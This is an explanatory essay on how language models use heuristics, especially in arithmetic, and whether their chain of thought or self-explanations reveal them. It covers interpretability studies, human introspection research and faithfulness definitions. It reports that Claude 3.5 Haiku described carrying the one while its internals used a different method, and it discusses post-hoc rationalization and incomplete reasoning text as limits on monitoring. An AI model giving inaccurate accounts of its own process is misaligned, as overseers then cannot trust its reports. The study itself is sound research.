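# Heuristics in language model reasoning, and whether the model's own account reveals them

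## Heuristics, written reasoning and what makes an account faithful

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. On a hard question, a current model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, and if a user asks afterwards how it reached the answer, it will give an explanation. Researchers can also find out how a model reaches an answer without asking it, and they often find that it uses a heuristic, which is a rule that uses part of the available information to reach an answer quickly and is often but not always right. People who rely on a model's reasoning to check its advice or watch it for misbehaviour need to know whether that reasoning would reveal such a rule.

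### Heuristics in people and in models

Psychologists studied heuristics in people first. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, describe them as efficient processes, conscious or unconscious, that "ignore part of the information". Suppose someone who knows little about tennis has to guess the winner of a Wimbledon match. They could look up each player's seeding, past titles and wins this season, or, if they have heard of only one of the players, they could just pick that one. Novices' guesses agree with this recognition rule about 90% of the time. The rule is reasonable because players mostly become famous by winning, but it can fail when the famous player is injured.

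Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier point out that logical and statistical methods also rest on assumptions, and that many real decisions don't meet them. How well a heuristic works therefore has to be measured case by case, although an older view held that saving effort with one always leads to more errors. A heuristic can be sound in the setting where someone uses it. The word "bias" fits only when the rule pushes answers in a wrong direction or gives weight to something that should carry none.

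*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason in several steps, describes work by Lin and colleagues on arithmetic that models do without writing anything down. The models often ignored the order of the numbers and operations in a problem. This is harmless in addition, because 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 are equal, but it is an error in subtraction. The error may never show if every problem follows the same template, with the larger number first, because a model that ignores order still gets 2 from 5 and 3. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed once they shuffled the order of the premises. A high score on the fixed template would not have shown which method the models were using.

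### Inside one pass, and across passes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers at every stage are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The software adds that token to the text and starts the next pass, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes.

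A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls it a stream of "synthetic text" and notes that models specially trained to produce it were still new in 2024. This text can help the model work out the answer, because a model has a fixed number of layers and can do only so many steps in sequence in one pass through them. Merrill and Sabharwal, whose theoretical work Pan and colleagues review, showed (on standard assumptions in the theory of computation) that a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, cannot solve certain problems in one pass, however well it is trained. One such problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in an arbitrarily large network, where the number of steps grows with the size of the network while the number of layers stays fixed.

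Writing gets round this limit. If a model has *L* layers and writes *T* tokens before it answers, the longest sequence of steps that build on one another grows from about *L* to about *L* × *T*. With 80 layers and a chain of thought of 500 tokens, it grows from 80 layer-steps to 40,000. The text also works as an external memory, so a model that has written "17 × 6 = 102" can use the 102 in later passes without working it out again. Cabannes and colleagues found components inside models that specialise in reusing earlier text this way, which Pan and colleagues illustrate with a model that attends to the words "Step 4" when writing "Step 5".

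A chain of thought can carry results from one pass to the next, but the work inside a single pass leaves no text. In the example, the text shows that 17 × 6 came to 102, but not how the model got 102. The model might have recalled the answer, calculated it properly, or made a rough estimate that another rule then corrected. A heuristic that operates within one pass can therefore leave no trace in the writing, even if every written line is true. A heuristic that stretches over many passes, such as trying the options in order and stopping at the first that fits, is more likely to appear in the text, because the model may need its own notes to follow it.

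At each layer, a pass can draw not only on the text but also on activations that earlier passes left in memory at the layer below. A result that emerges only near the top of the stack still has to become a token before it can re-enter at the bottom, but the stored activations leave room for work that the words don't express. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pfau and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and models could still solve complex problems. They suggest that the meaning of the reasoning text may sometimes matter less than the additional passes it allows.

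### True accounts and complete accounts

A self-report is anything a model writes about how it reaches an answer, either in its chain of thought or when someone asks. A self-report is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a similar definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A self-report is complete if it includes everything that affected the answer.

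A model's explanation can leave out a heuristic that affected its choice. Suppose a user asks a model which of two hotels to book, the Alder or the Birch, and the model chooses by adding up points: two for the cheaper hotel, two for the hotel the user listed first, and three for the better location. The Alder gets four points for being cheaper and listed first, while the Birch gets three for its location. The model picks the Alder and writes that it did so because the Alder is cheaper.

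That is true, because if the prices had been swapped, the Birch would have won by five points to two. But the Birch would also have won by five to two if the user had typed the names in the other order. What the account includes is faithful, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the effect of order. If the model had instead praised the Alder's breakfast, which earns no points, the account would have been unfaithful.

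A factor is verbalized if the model names it in its reasoning as a reason for its answer. In this case, the model verbalized the price but not the order. The remark about breakfast would be a post-hoc rationalization, which is reasoning text that defends an answer already settled by something else.

Researchers disagree about whether an omission makes an account unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful account to meet all four of its conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. The account of the hotel choice therefore fails. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation in ordinary language compresses what happened and should not be expected to include every influence. On this view, some chains of thought that researchers have marked as unfaithful may only be incomplete.

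It seems better to keep the two words separate because the two failures cause different harm. If the model's account mentions price but not the order of the list, a user can correctly learn from it that price mattered. But an auditor can't learn from it whether list order can change the model's recommendations, and might wrongly conclude that price was the only factor.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* suggests that, in practice, an account is detailed enough if an outsider can use it to arrive at the same answer as the model. The paper also concedes that such an account can still omit a cue in the prompt. In the hotel example, a reader who knows only that the model favours the cheaper hotel will correctly predict the Alder, and will still predict the Alder after the user has swapped the names.

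*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness in terms of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. The chain of thought is sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. If it is incomplete, some information has gone directly from the prompt to the answer, as the order of the hotels did. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. None of these properties guarantees another. A chain of thought can predict the answer without causing it, and it can cause the answer while leaving out part of the prompt that mattered. Necessity is the only one of the three that nobody can establish by reading transcripts, because testing it requires altering the reasoning text and checking whether the answer changes.

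Pan and colleagues give a reason to expect a model's written account to be incomplete. Models often work on a question in several ways at once, for instance by recalling the answer while also calculating it, but text can only present one thing after another. The account may describe one of those ways accurately and omit the rest.

### How to find a heuristic without taking the model's word for it

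An analyst can learn of a heuristic from the model's own account, infer it from many outputs, or use a tool to read it from the activations. If someone asks the model the hotel question five hundred times, with the names in random order, the counts will show the preference for the first name whatever explanation the model gives. These methods can give different results. After adding 36 and 59, Anthropic's model Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but its activations showed that it had used a different method.

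To judge a self-report, though, researchers need to know the heuristic from some independent source. They have three.

- They can trace the internals. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Ablation means switching off a part of the model to see what changes in its output. The two answer different questions, since a probe shows only that the information is present. A probe might well find in the activations which hotel came first, simply because the model keeps track of word order, and the model might make no use of that in choosing. Pan and colleagues therefore call for causal tests, in which researchers intervene on the model itself.
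- They can vary the input, by changing one thing in the prompt and comparing the answers. This needs no access to the internals, and it can establish that a factor matters and roughly how much. It says little about how the factor does its work.
- They can train the rule in. Researchers continue a model's training on examples that follow a rule of their own choosing, until the model follows it too. They then know the rule because they wrote it, and can check the model's behaviour against it. The drawback is artificiality, since an implanted rule may sit in the model differently from one that the model picked up in ordinary training, and may be easier or harder to report.

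### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists found the same problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and explained why. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, possibly because shoppers tend to wait until they have seen everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

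Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their choices often judge what would be a plausible cause and report that, without consulting any memory of how they chose. The quality of the knit is a more plausible reason to like a pair of stockings than its place on a table. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some of the shoppers may have known about the position effect and denied it to avoid looking silly. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but say their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

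Their theory implies that people will be right when the true cause is also a plausible one. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked the readers how each fact had affected each rating. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the true effects, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility.

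The more important result came from observers who had never seen the file and guessed how such facts would affect such ratings. Their guesses were as accurate as the readers' reports, both where the readers did well (0.98 for intelligence) and where they did badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, in which a report counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. For a language model, the corresponding notion is privileged access, meaning access to information about itself that an outsider could not get from the same inputs.

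One reply is that Nisbett and Wilson's participants were asked the wrong questions, and at the wrong time. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they were attending to during a task, but start to infer when asked about anything else or asked too late. People give much more accurate reports when they talk while they work. In one card-sorting experiment they review, participants stated a rule on each trial and then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon accept that such reports leave things out, and quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is reliable "only for what it positively contains". In the terms above, such a record may be faithful but incomplete.

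*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, raises a different objection. It argues that the shoppers were asked to identify the causes of a decision, and that their failure to do so shows nothing about whether they could observe themselves deciding. This may well be a sound philosophical defense of introspection, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether position influenced the choice.

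The best evidence that people are sometimes accurate about how they make choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, which differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common heuristics. Morris and colleagues worked out from the choices which weights and heuristics each person had really used. Only about 40% had weighed up all the attributes in the textbook way. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have judged accurate reports to be wrong.

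The weights participants reported had an average correlation with their real weights of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes, and 0.57 with films. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their whole combination of heuristics correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. This time, observers did worse than the participants, although they saw every choice their partner had made and earned money for accuracy. Their average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted that participants would average a correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

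Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The participants also knew from the start that they should watch how they chose, and the attributes were named and visible. People choosing stockings, by contrast, have no reason to think about the left and right ends of a table. Both sets of results fit Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attended to. Language models may likewise be able to explain their own decisions accurately some of the time, as *Self-Interpretability* (2025) proposes. Their explanations can also be compared with those of an observer, in this case a second model that looks at the same inputs and outputs and tries to name the rule. If the second model does equally well, the first model's accurate self-report is no evidence of privileged access.

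## How open-weight models do arithmetic with many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for heuristics because the textbook method is familiar and nobody disputes the right answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read and change any activation. They concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers over others. They found that the models had neither learned a general procedure like column subtraction nor memorized the answers.

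The four models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers gave them no extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt was four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", and the model had to give the answer as its next token. The whole calculation therefore took place in one forward pass, with no chain of thought in which the model could have described it.

### Finding the neurons that matter

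In each layer of a language model, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the activations at each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the important components by swapping activations between prompts. They ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations, then ran it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If that component matters to the calculation, 158 becomes less probable and 38, the answer to the first prompt, becomes more probable. A component's score is the average of the two relative changes. If a swap cut the probability of 158 from 80% to 40% and raised that of 38 from 1% to 2%, the score would be ½ × (40/40 + 1/1) = 1.

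In Llama3-8B, only six attention heads were needed for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads help with every operation. One copies the first number to the final position, another the operator and the third the second number, and the MLPs there process all three together. A probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

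As a check, the researchers kept these components and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages over many sums. The reduced model reproduced 96% of the full model's behaviour, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. They then repeated the swaps on single neurons and found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. About 45% of the neurons that mattered for one operation were unique to it.

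### How small boosts add up to 158

A neuron responds to a pattern in the incoming activations and adds a fixed set of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response, to the outgoing activations. Many of the neurons that matter for arithmetic raise the scores of certain number tokens this way, and the model later turns those scores into probabilities. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of tokens in that range. It can do this for 226 − 68 before the model has worked out the exact answer, because the rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to show that the answer is in that range.

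Nikankin and colleagues sorted such rules into five types:

- A range rule applies when one of the numbers, or the answer, falls in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- A remainder rule applies when a number leaves a certain remainder on division. One neuron favours answers divisible by 8, such as 192 and 384.
- A digit-pattern rule applies when a number fits a template, such as having a 5 in the tens place.
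- An identical-numbers rule applies when both numbers in the sum are the same. In subtraction it favours 0.
- A multi-result rule, which occurs only in division, favours between two and four unrelated answers.

The subtraction 226 − 68 matches many rules at once. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one rule adds a point to numbers between 150 and 180, another to numbers with a 5 in the tens place, and a third to numbers ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points, while 168, 153 and 258 get two each, because 168 has the wrong tens digit, 153 has the wrong last digit, and 258 is too large. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and their boosts differ in size.

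All three of these are direct heuristics, which depend on both numbers in the sum and raise the scores of possible answers. Indirect heuristics depend on only one of the numbers and often supply information to later layers. A neuron that responds because 226 is even can't by itself narrow down the answer, but a later neuron could combine this with the fact that 68 is even and favour even answers.

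### Switching the rules off

To label a neuron, the researchers compared the arithmetic problems that activated it most with the problems that a rule covers. If the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, the neuron received that rule's label, and it could receive several. They matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation with at least one type of rule. That figure is not strong evidence by itself, because the researchers drew up the rule types after looking at neurons and allowed many different intervals, remainders and digit patterns, which made some match fairly easy to find. They acknowledge that people defined these categories and that the model may divide up the computation differently.

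The ablations are more convincing because they test whether the labels predict which sums the model will get wrong. In one test, the researchers switched off every neuron with a given label, then gave the model 100 sums that the rule covered and 100 that it did not. Accuracy, which had averaged 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the covered sums and by less on the others. A partial loss is expected if the model combines many rules, since the remaining rules still favour the right answer. Some neurons also fail to respond to some of the sums their rule should cover, so the model was not relying on them in every case.

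In another test, the researchers chose which neurons to switch off separately for each sum. They used the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons picked at random from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero.

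Pythia's developers also published copies of the model from different points in its training. The final set of rules built up gradually between the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, after 23,000 training steps, and the last, after 143,000. At each stage, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Targeted ablation also cut accuracy at every stage, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

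The rules fail on some problems. With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones, the problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons' combined boost to the right answer was slightly lower. Either some of them responded weakly or their output did little to promote the right token. The sample was small and the difference slight, so the weaker boost is only a tentative explanation for the errors.

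### Numbers on a dial

On a rival account, models add using something closer to a single method. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, after further training had raised its accuracy on addition to 99.7%. They found that it represents numbers partly through features that repeat at regular intervals. A feature with a period of 10 encodes the last digit, because it takes the same value for 8, 18, 28 and so on. Each feature is a wave. For example, cos(2π(*n* − 8)/10) peaks at every whole number *n* that ends in 8.

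When the model answers "Put together 15 and 93", waves with long periods raise the scores of all numbers near 108. A wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and waves with periods of 5 and 10 raise the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. The nearest other numbers that end in 8 are 98 and 118, so the estimate of size can be off by several units without causing a mistake. The sum of the five strongest waves alone was enough to single out 108.

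When Zhou and colleagues filtered the slow waves out of the MLPs' output, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right. When they filtered the fast waves out of the attention heads' output, accuracy fell to 78% and the errors were smaller than 6. Both kinds of error fit the proposed mechanism. The evidence is weaker for models whose activations the researchers could not inspect. All the errors they found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, which fits the theory, but forgetting to carry a one also produces an error of 10.

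Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without any extra training. They describe each number as a point on a helix, given by its position on a line and on four dials with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. That takes nine values:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

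The model adds two numbers by turning the dials. To add 5 to 7, it turns each dial 5 places from 7. The dial with a period of 10 ends at 2, the last digit of 12, and the dial with a period of 100 ends at 12. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer token.

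To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced real activations with the fitted helix. The helix restored about 86% as much of the correct answer's score as the real activations did. For multiplication by 1.5, it restored about 66%, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix misses. The main gap in the explanation is how the model combines two helices into one. The researchers suspect that it uses the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not isolate that calculation, and they accept that combining helices may be one of several methods the model uses.

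The two accounts overlap. A neuron that reads the dial with a period of 10 will respond to every answer ending in a particular digit, such as 8, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern rule. They regard the periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism. The accounts differ on whether the model first computes the sum in one operation and then reads off the result, or whether many rules constrain the answer without any such operation. Settling this would require isolating the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. The two teams may also have observed different behaviour. GPT-J got 23% of additions right for Nikankin and colleagues, and 80.5% for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used smaller numbers and put instructions in the prompt. Neither account involves carrying ones from column to column, which is how Claude said it had added 36 and 59.

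### Looking one digit ahead

Nikankin and colleagues also note that all their models read a number such as 226 as a single token. People need to separate the digits to do column arithmetic, so a model that reads and writes one digit at a time might use a different method. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied three such models (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma-2) and found another heuristic.

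These models write an answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 293, a model already needs to take account of any carry from the tens. The heuristic is to look one digit ahead and no further. Here the tens digits, 4 and 9, add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units are, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Whether there is a carry now depends on the units, which the heuristic ignores, so the model has to guess between 3 and 4. (The answer is 402.)

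The models did make most of their mistakes when the tens digits added to 9. Probes also showed that, while a model was choosing the first digit, its activations held little information about the last digit of the answer. The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers ran the model on 347 + 231, but replaced the activations of the neurons that handle the tens digit with those from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. In 200 such trials, the probability of the original first digit fell by an average of 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

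Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can add up to any total from 0 to 18, and the heuristic has to guess only when the total is 9, so the expected accuracy is (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/19 = 0.974. This calculation treats the 19 totals as equally common, but 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, more than for any other total, so the expected accuracy is nearer 95%. The models scored 92.2%, 94.0% and 98.8%.

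Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, which is higher than the heuristic allows. It got the whole answer right in 94% of sums where a carry passed through a 9, and in 80% of sums with a 9 and no carry. Guessing would get the first digit right in about half of these sums. The heuristic predicts well where the models will go wrong, but the larger Gemma model seems to use some information from digits further to the right.

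Llama-3 writes three digits per token, and it had the same difficulty with carries between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the first token of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, and the model often missed such carries. So a model can use a bag of rules to produce one token and a short lookahead to coordinate it with the next.

### The same sum in digits, words and code

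Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rules apply across formats. They gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories. The format greatly affected accuracy, with Llama-3-8B getting 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in stories. But the researchers found a core of neurons that mattered in all three formats. Switching these neurons off badly impaired the models' arithmetic, while switching off the same number at random had little effect.

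They then took problems that a model had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model used the same mechanism in both formats, and that the failures came from the state of that mechanism. The repairs don't quite establish this, because the neurons are in later layers and help to promote the answer, so copying their activations may just have copied the answer.

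The labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fitted exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, although the sets of labels overlapped considerably. A neuron that seems to detect even numbers in bare sums may therefore fit somewhat different rules in a story, which is another reason not to take the rule types too literally.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared larger parts of five models, including three from the Qwen3 series. A model used similar components to solve "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different ones when it only had to spell out the expression without calculating. The components for arithmetic were also largely separate from those for grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Putting a sum into words evidently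 doesn't depend on the components that solve it. However, none of these tasks asked for an explanation, so the results don't show that a model cannot describe its own arithmetic.

### Bags of heuristics beyond arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that their findings could apply to other kinds of reasoning. Some researchers go further and propose that everything a language model does comes from a bag of heuristics.

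The best-known example outside arithmetic is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs. Probes can recover the state of the board from the model's activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all had learned the board's layout.

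Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that OthelloGPT, a model that keeps track of an Othello board, updates it with many separate rules rather than one exact method. One neuron responds when someone has just played on square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. It does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The marking is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. A later study, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, also describes rules that the model applies when a certain number of discs need flipping in a certain direction.

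Models may rely on many small rules because a forward pass has a limited number of steps. A model with eight layers can't update a game board one move at a time for 40 moves, so it needs rules that it can apply in parallel. Carrying digits from column to column is also a step-by-step method. Nikankin and colleagues note that enough rules could in principle cover every position on a board of fixed size, whereas no heuristic is likely to cover every possible sum.

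The bag of heuristics is hard to test as a theory of all models, because any computation would qualify if there is no limit on the number of rules or how they combine. A pocket calculator is made of simple logic gates, for example, but we wouldn't normally say that it adds by heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) takes a more testable approach. Nikankin and colleagues started from the neurons and described the patterns they found, whereas this paper starts from the task and sets out several candidate explanations, including the correct rule for comparing two quantities. It measures how well each candidate predicts the model's answers and the effects of interventions. Because another candidate could have predicted these better, the heuristics' success is stronger evidence that the model uses them.

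Others object that models also search, plan and follow general procedures. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did unusually well on a shift of 13, by far the most common one in its training text, which suggests memorization. But it also did well on small shifts and got worse as they grew, as if it were moving along the alphabet one letter at a time and sometimes making a mistake. Memorized shortcuts alone would not explain its success with a shift of one. A defender of the heuristic view can reply that a rule for moving one place forward, applied several times, would produce the same results. But a defender who says this concedes much of the objection, because most people would call repeating a simple step until the task is done an algorithm.

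In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that improving models' mathematical ability might require fundamental changes to how developers train and design them. Models have since become much better at mathematics. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues described models that can tackle problems up to graduate level, and models now prove new theorems. This progress doesn't conflict with the 2024 experiments, which tested only answers that models gave immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can split a hard calculation into easy ones, and may still use many small rules for each.

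## How Claude added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

The experiments on open-weight models recorded only answers, so there were no self-reports to compare with the rules inside the models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made that comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how it added 36 and 59 and asked it how it had got the answer. Claude described carrying the one, but the trace showed a rough estimate of the sum and a separate rule for its last digit.

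### A readable stand-in for part of the model

The researchers used an attribution graph, which is a diagram of what fed into a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one. A model's neurons are hard to use for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs with its own units, called features. The training penalized it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, but on average only 235 are active on a given token. Many of them respond to something recognizable, such as numbers ending in 6.

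Each graph covers one prompt and one output token, and links the active features. The first feature in a link contributes its response multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second, so a response of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5. The second feature adds up these contributions and responds if the total passes a threshold. The researchers then remove the least important features, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. They group the remaining features by hand and label each group.

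The most serious gap is that the method doesn't explain attention. The transcoder replaces the MLPs but not the attention heads, and the researchers copy from the real run which tokens each head attended to. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right, because the attention heads had done that part.

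The transcoder also reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. The researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which make the output match but can't be interpreted. The graph leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity affected the output. The transcoder might also reach the same output as the model through different steps. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the corresponding activations in the real model.

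### Near 92, and ending in 5

The researchers gave Claude the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature did, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated the feature.

The graph for 36 + 59 contained several parallel paths. On one, features for the rough size of the two numbers fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for the last digits fed a lookup feature for 6 and 9, which fed a feature for sums ending in 5. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.) Together these paths leave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

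In column addition, the first digit of the answer depends on the 1 carried from 6 + 9. Claude's estimate makes carrying unnecessary, since 36 plus roughly 60 is already in the nineties.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the lookup step to the way features add up their inputs. Suppose a single feature could recognize every pair of digits that makes 5, working directly from the digits. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the total it receives when the first digit is *a* and the second is *b*. Then

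*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4),

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs intermediate features for narrower cases, which a later feature can collect. Features for numbers ending in 5 do receive input from the lookup for 6 and 9, and from another for 7 and 8.

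The researchers then reversed the activations of one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but 6 + 6 would have made the second answer 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The 98 also does not rule out carrying, because 39 + 59 is 98 by the column method.

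Two other results are better evidence. Suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed the lookup for 6 and 9, Haiku's answers spread over a range of only about 5. If the model had been carrying, suppressing 6 + 9 should also have removed the carry, which would have produced some answers in the eighties.

### The same lookup in a list of citations

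The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which an observation period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that this period would end at minute 45.

Another was a citation of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. In the graph for this citation, Lindsey and colleagues found five features from the plain sums and features for the journal's founding date. When they replaced the lookup for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a cleaner test than the suppressions because we know in advance that the new last digit should be 8 (9 + 9 = 18).

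The lookup can also supply a step in a longer calculation. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing 9, but other features indicated that a multiplication remained, and Haiku answered 27. The graphs don't show how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

### Why the explanation was different

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum in one word, then asked it to explain briefly how it got 95. Haiku replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers also traced the 95 in this exchange, in case Haiku used a different method in conversation than for a bare sum, and found the same set of features.

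The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the method they learned at school. It learned to add by getting better at predicting answers, and a text that contains only "36+59=95" doesn't show how anyone worked it out. Training could therefore produce any internal method that gave the right number. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The caution is reasonable, because the trace shows how the model arrived at 95 but not how it produced its explanation about carrying.

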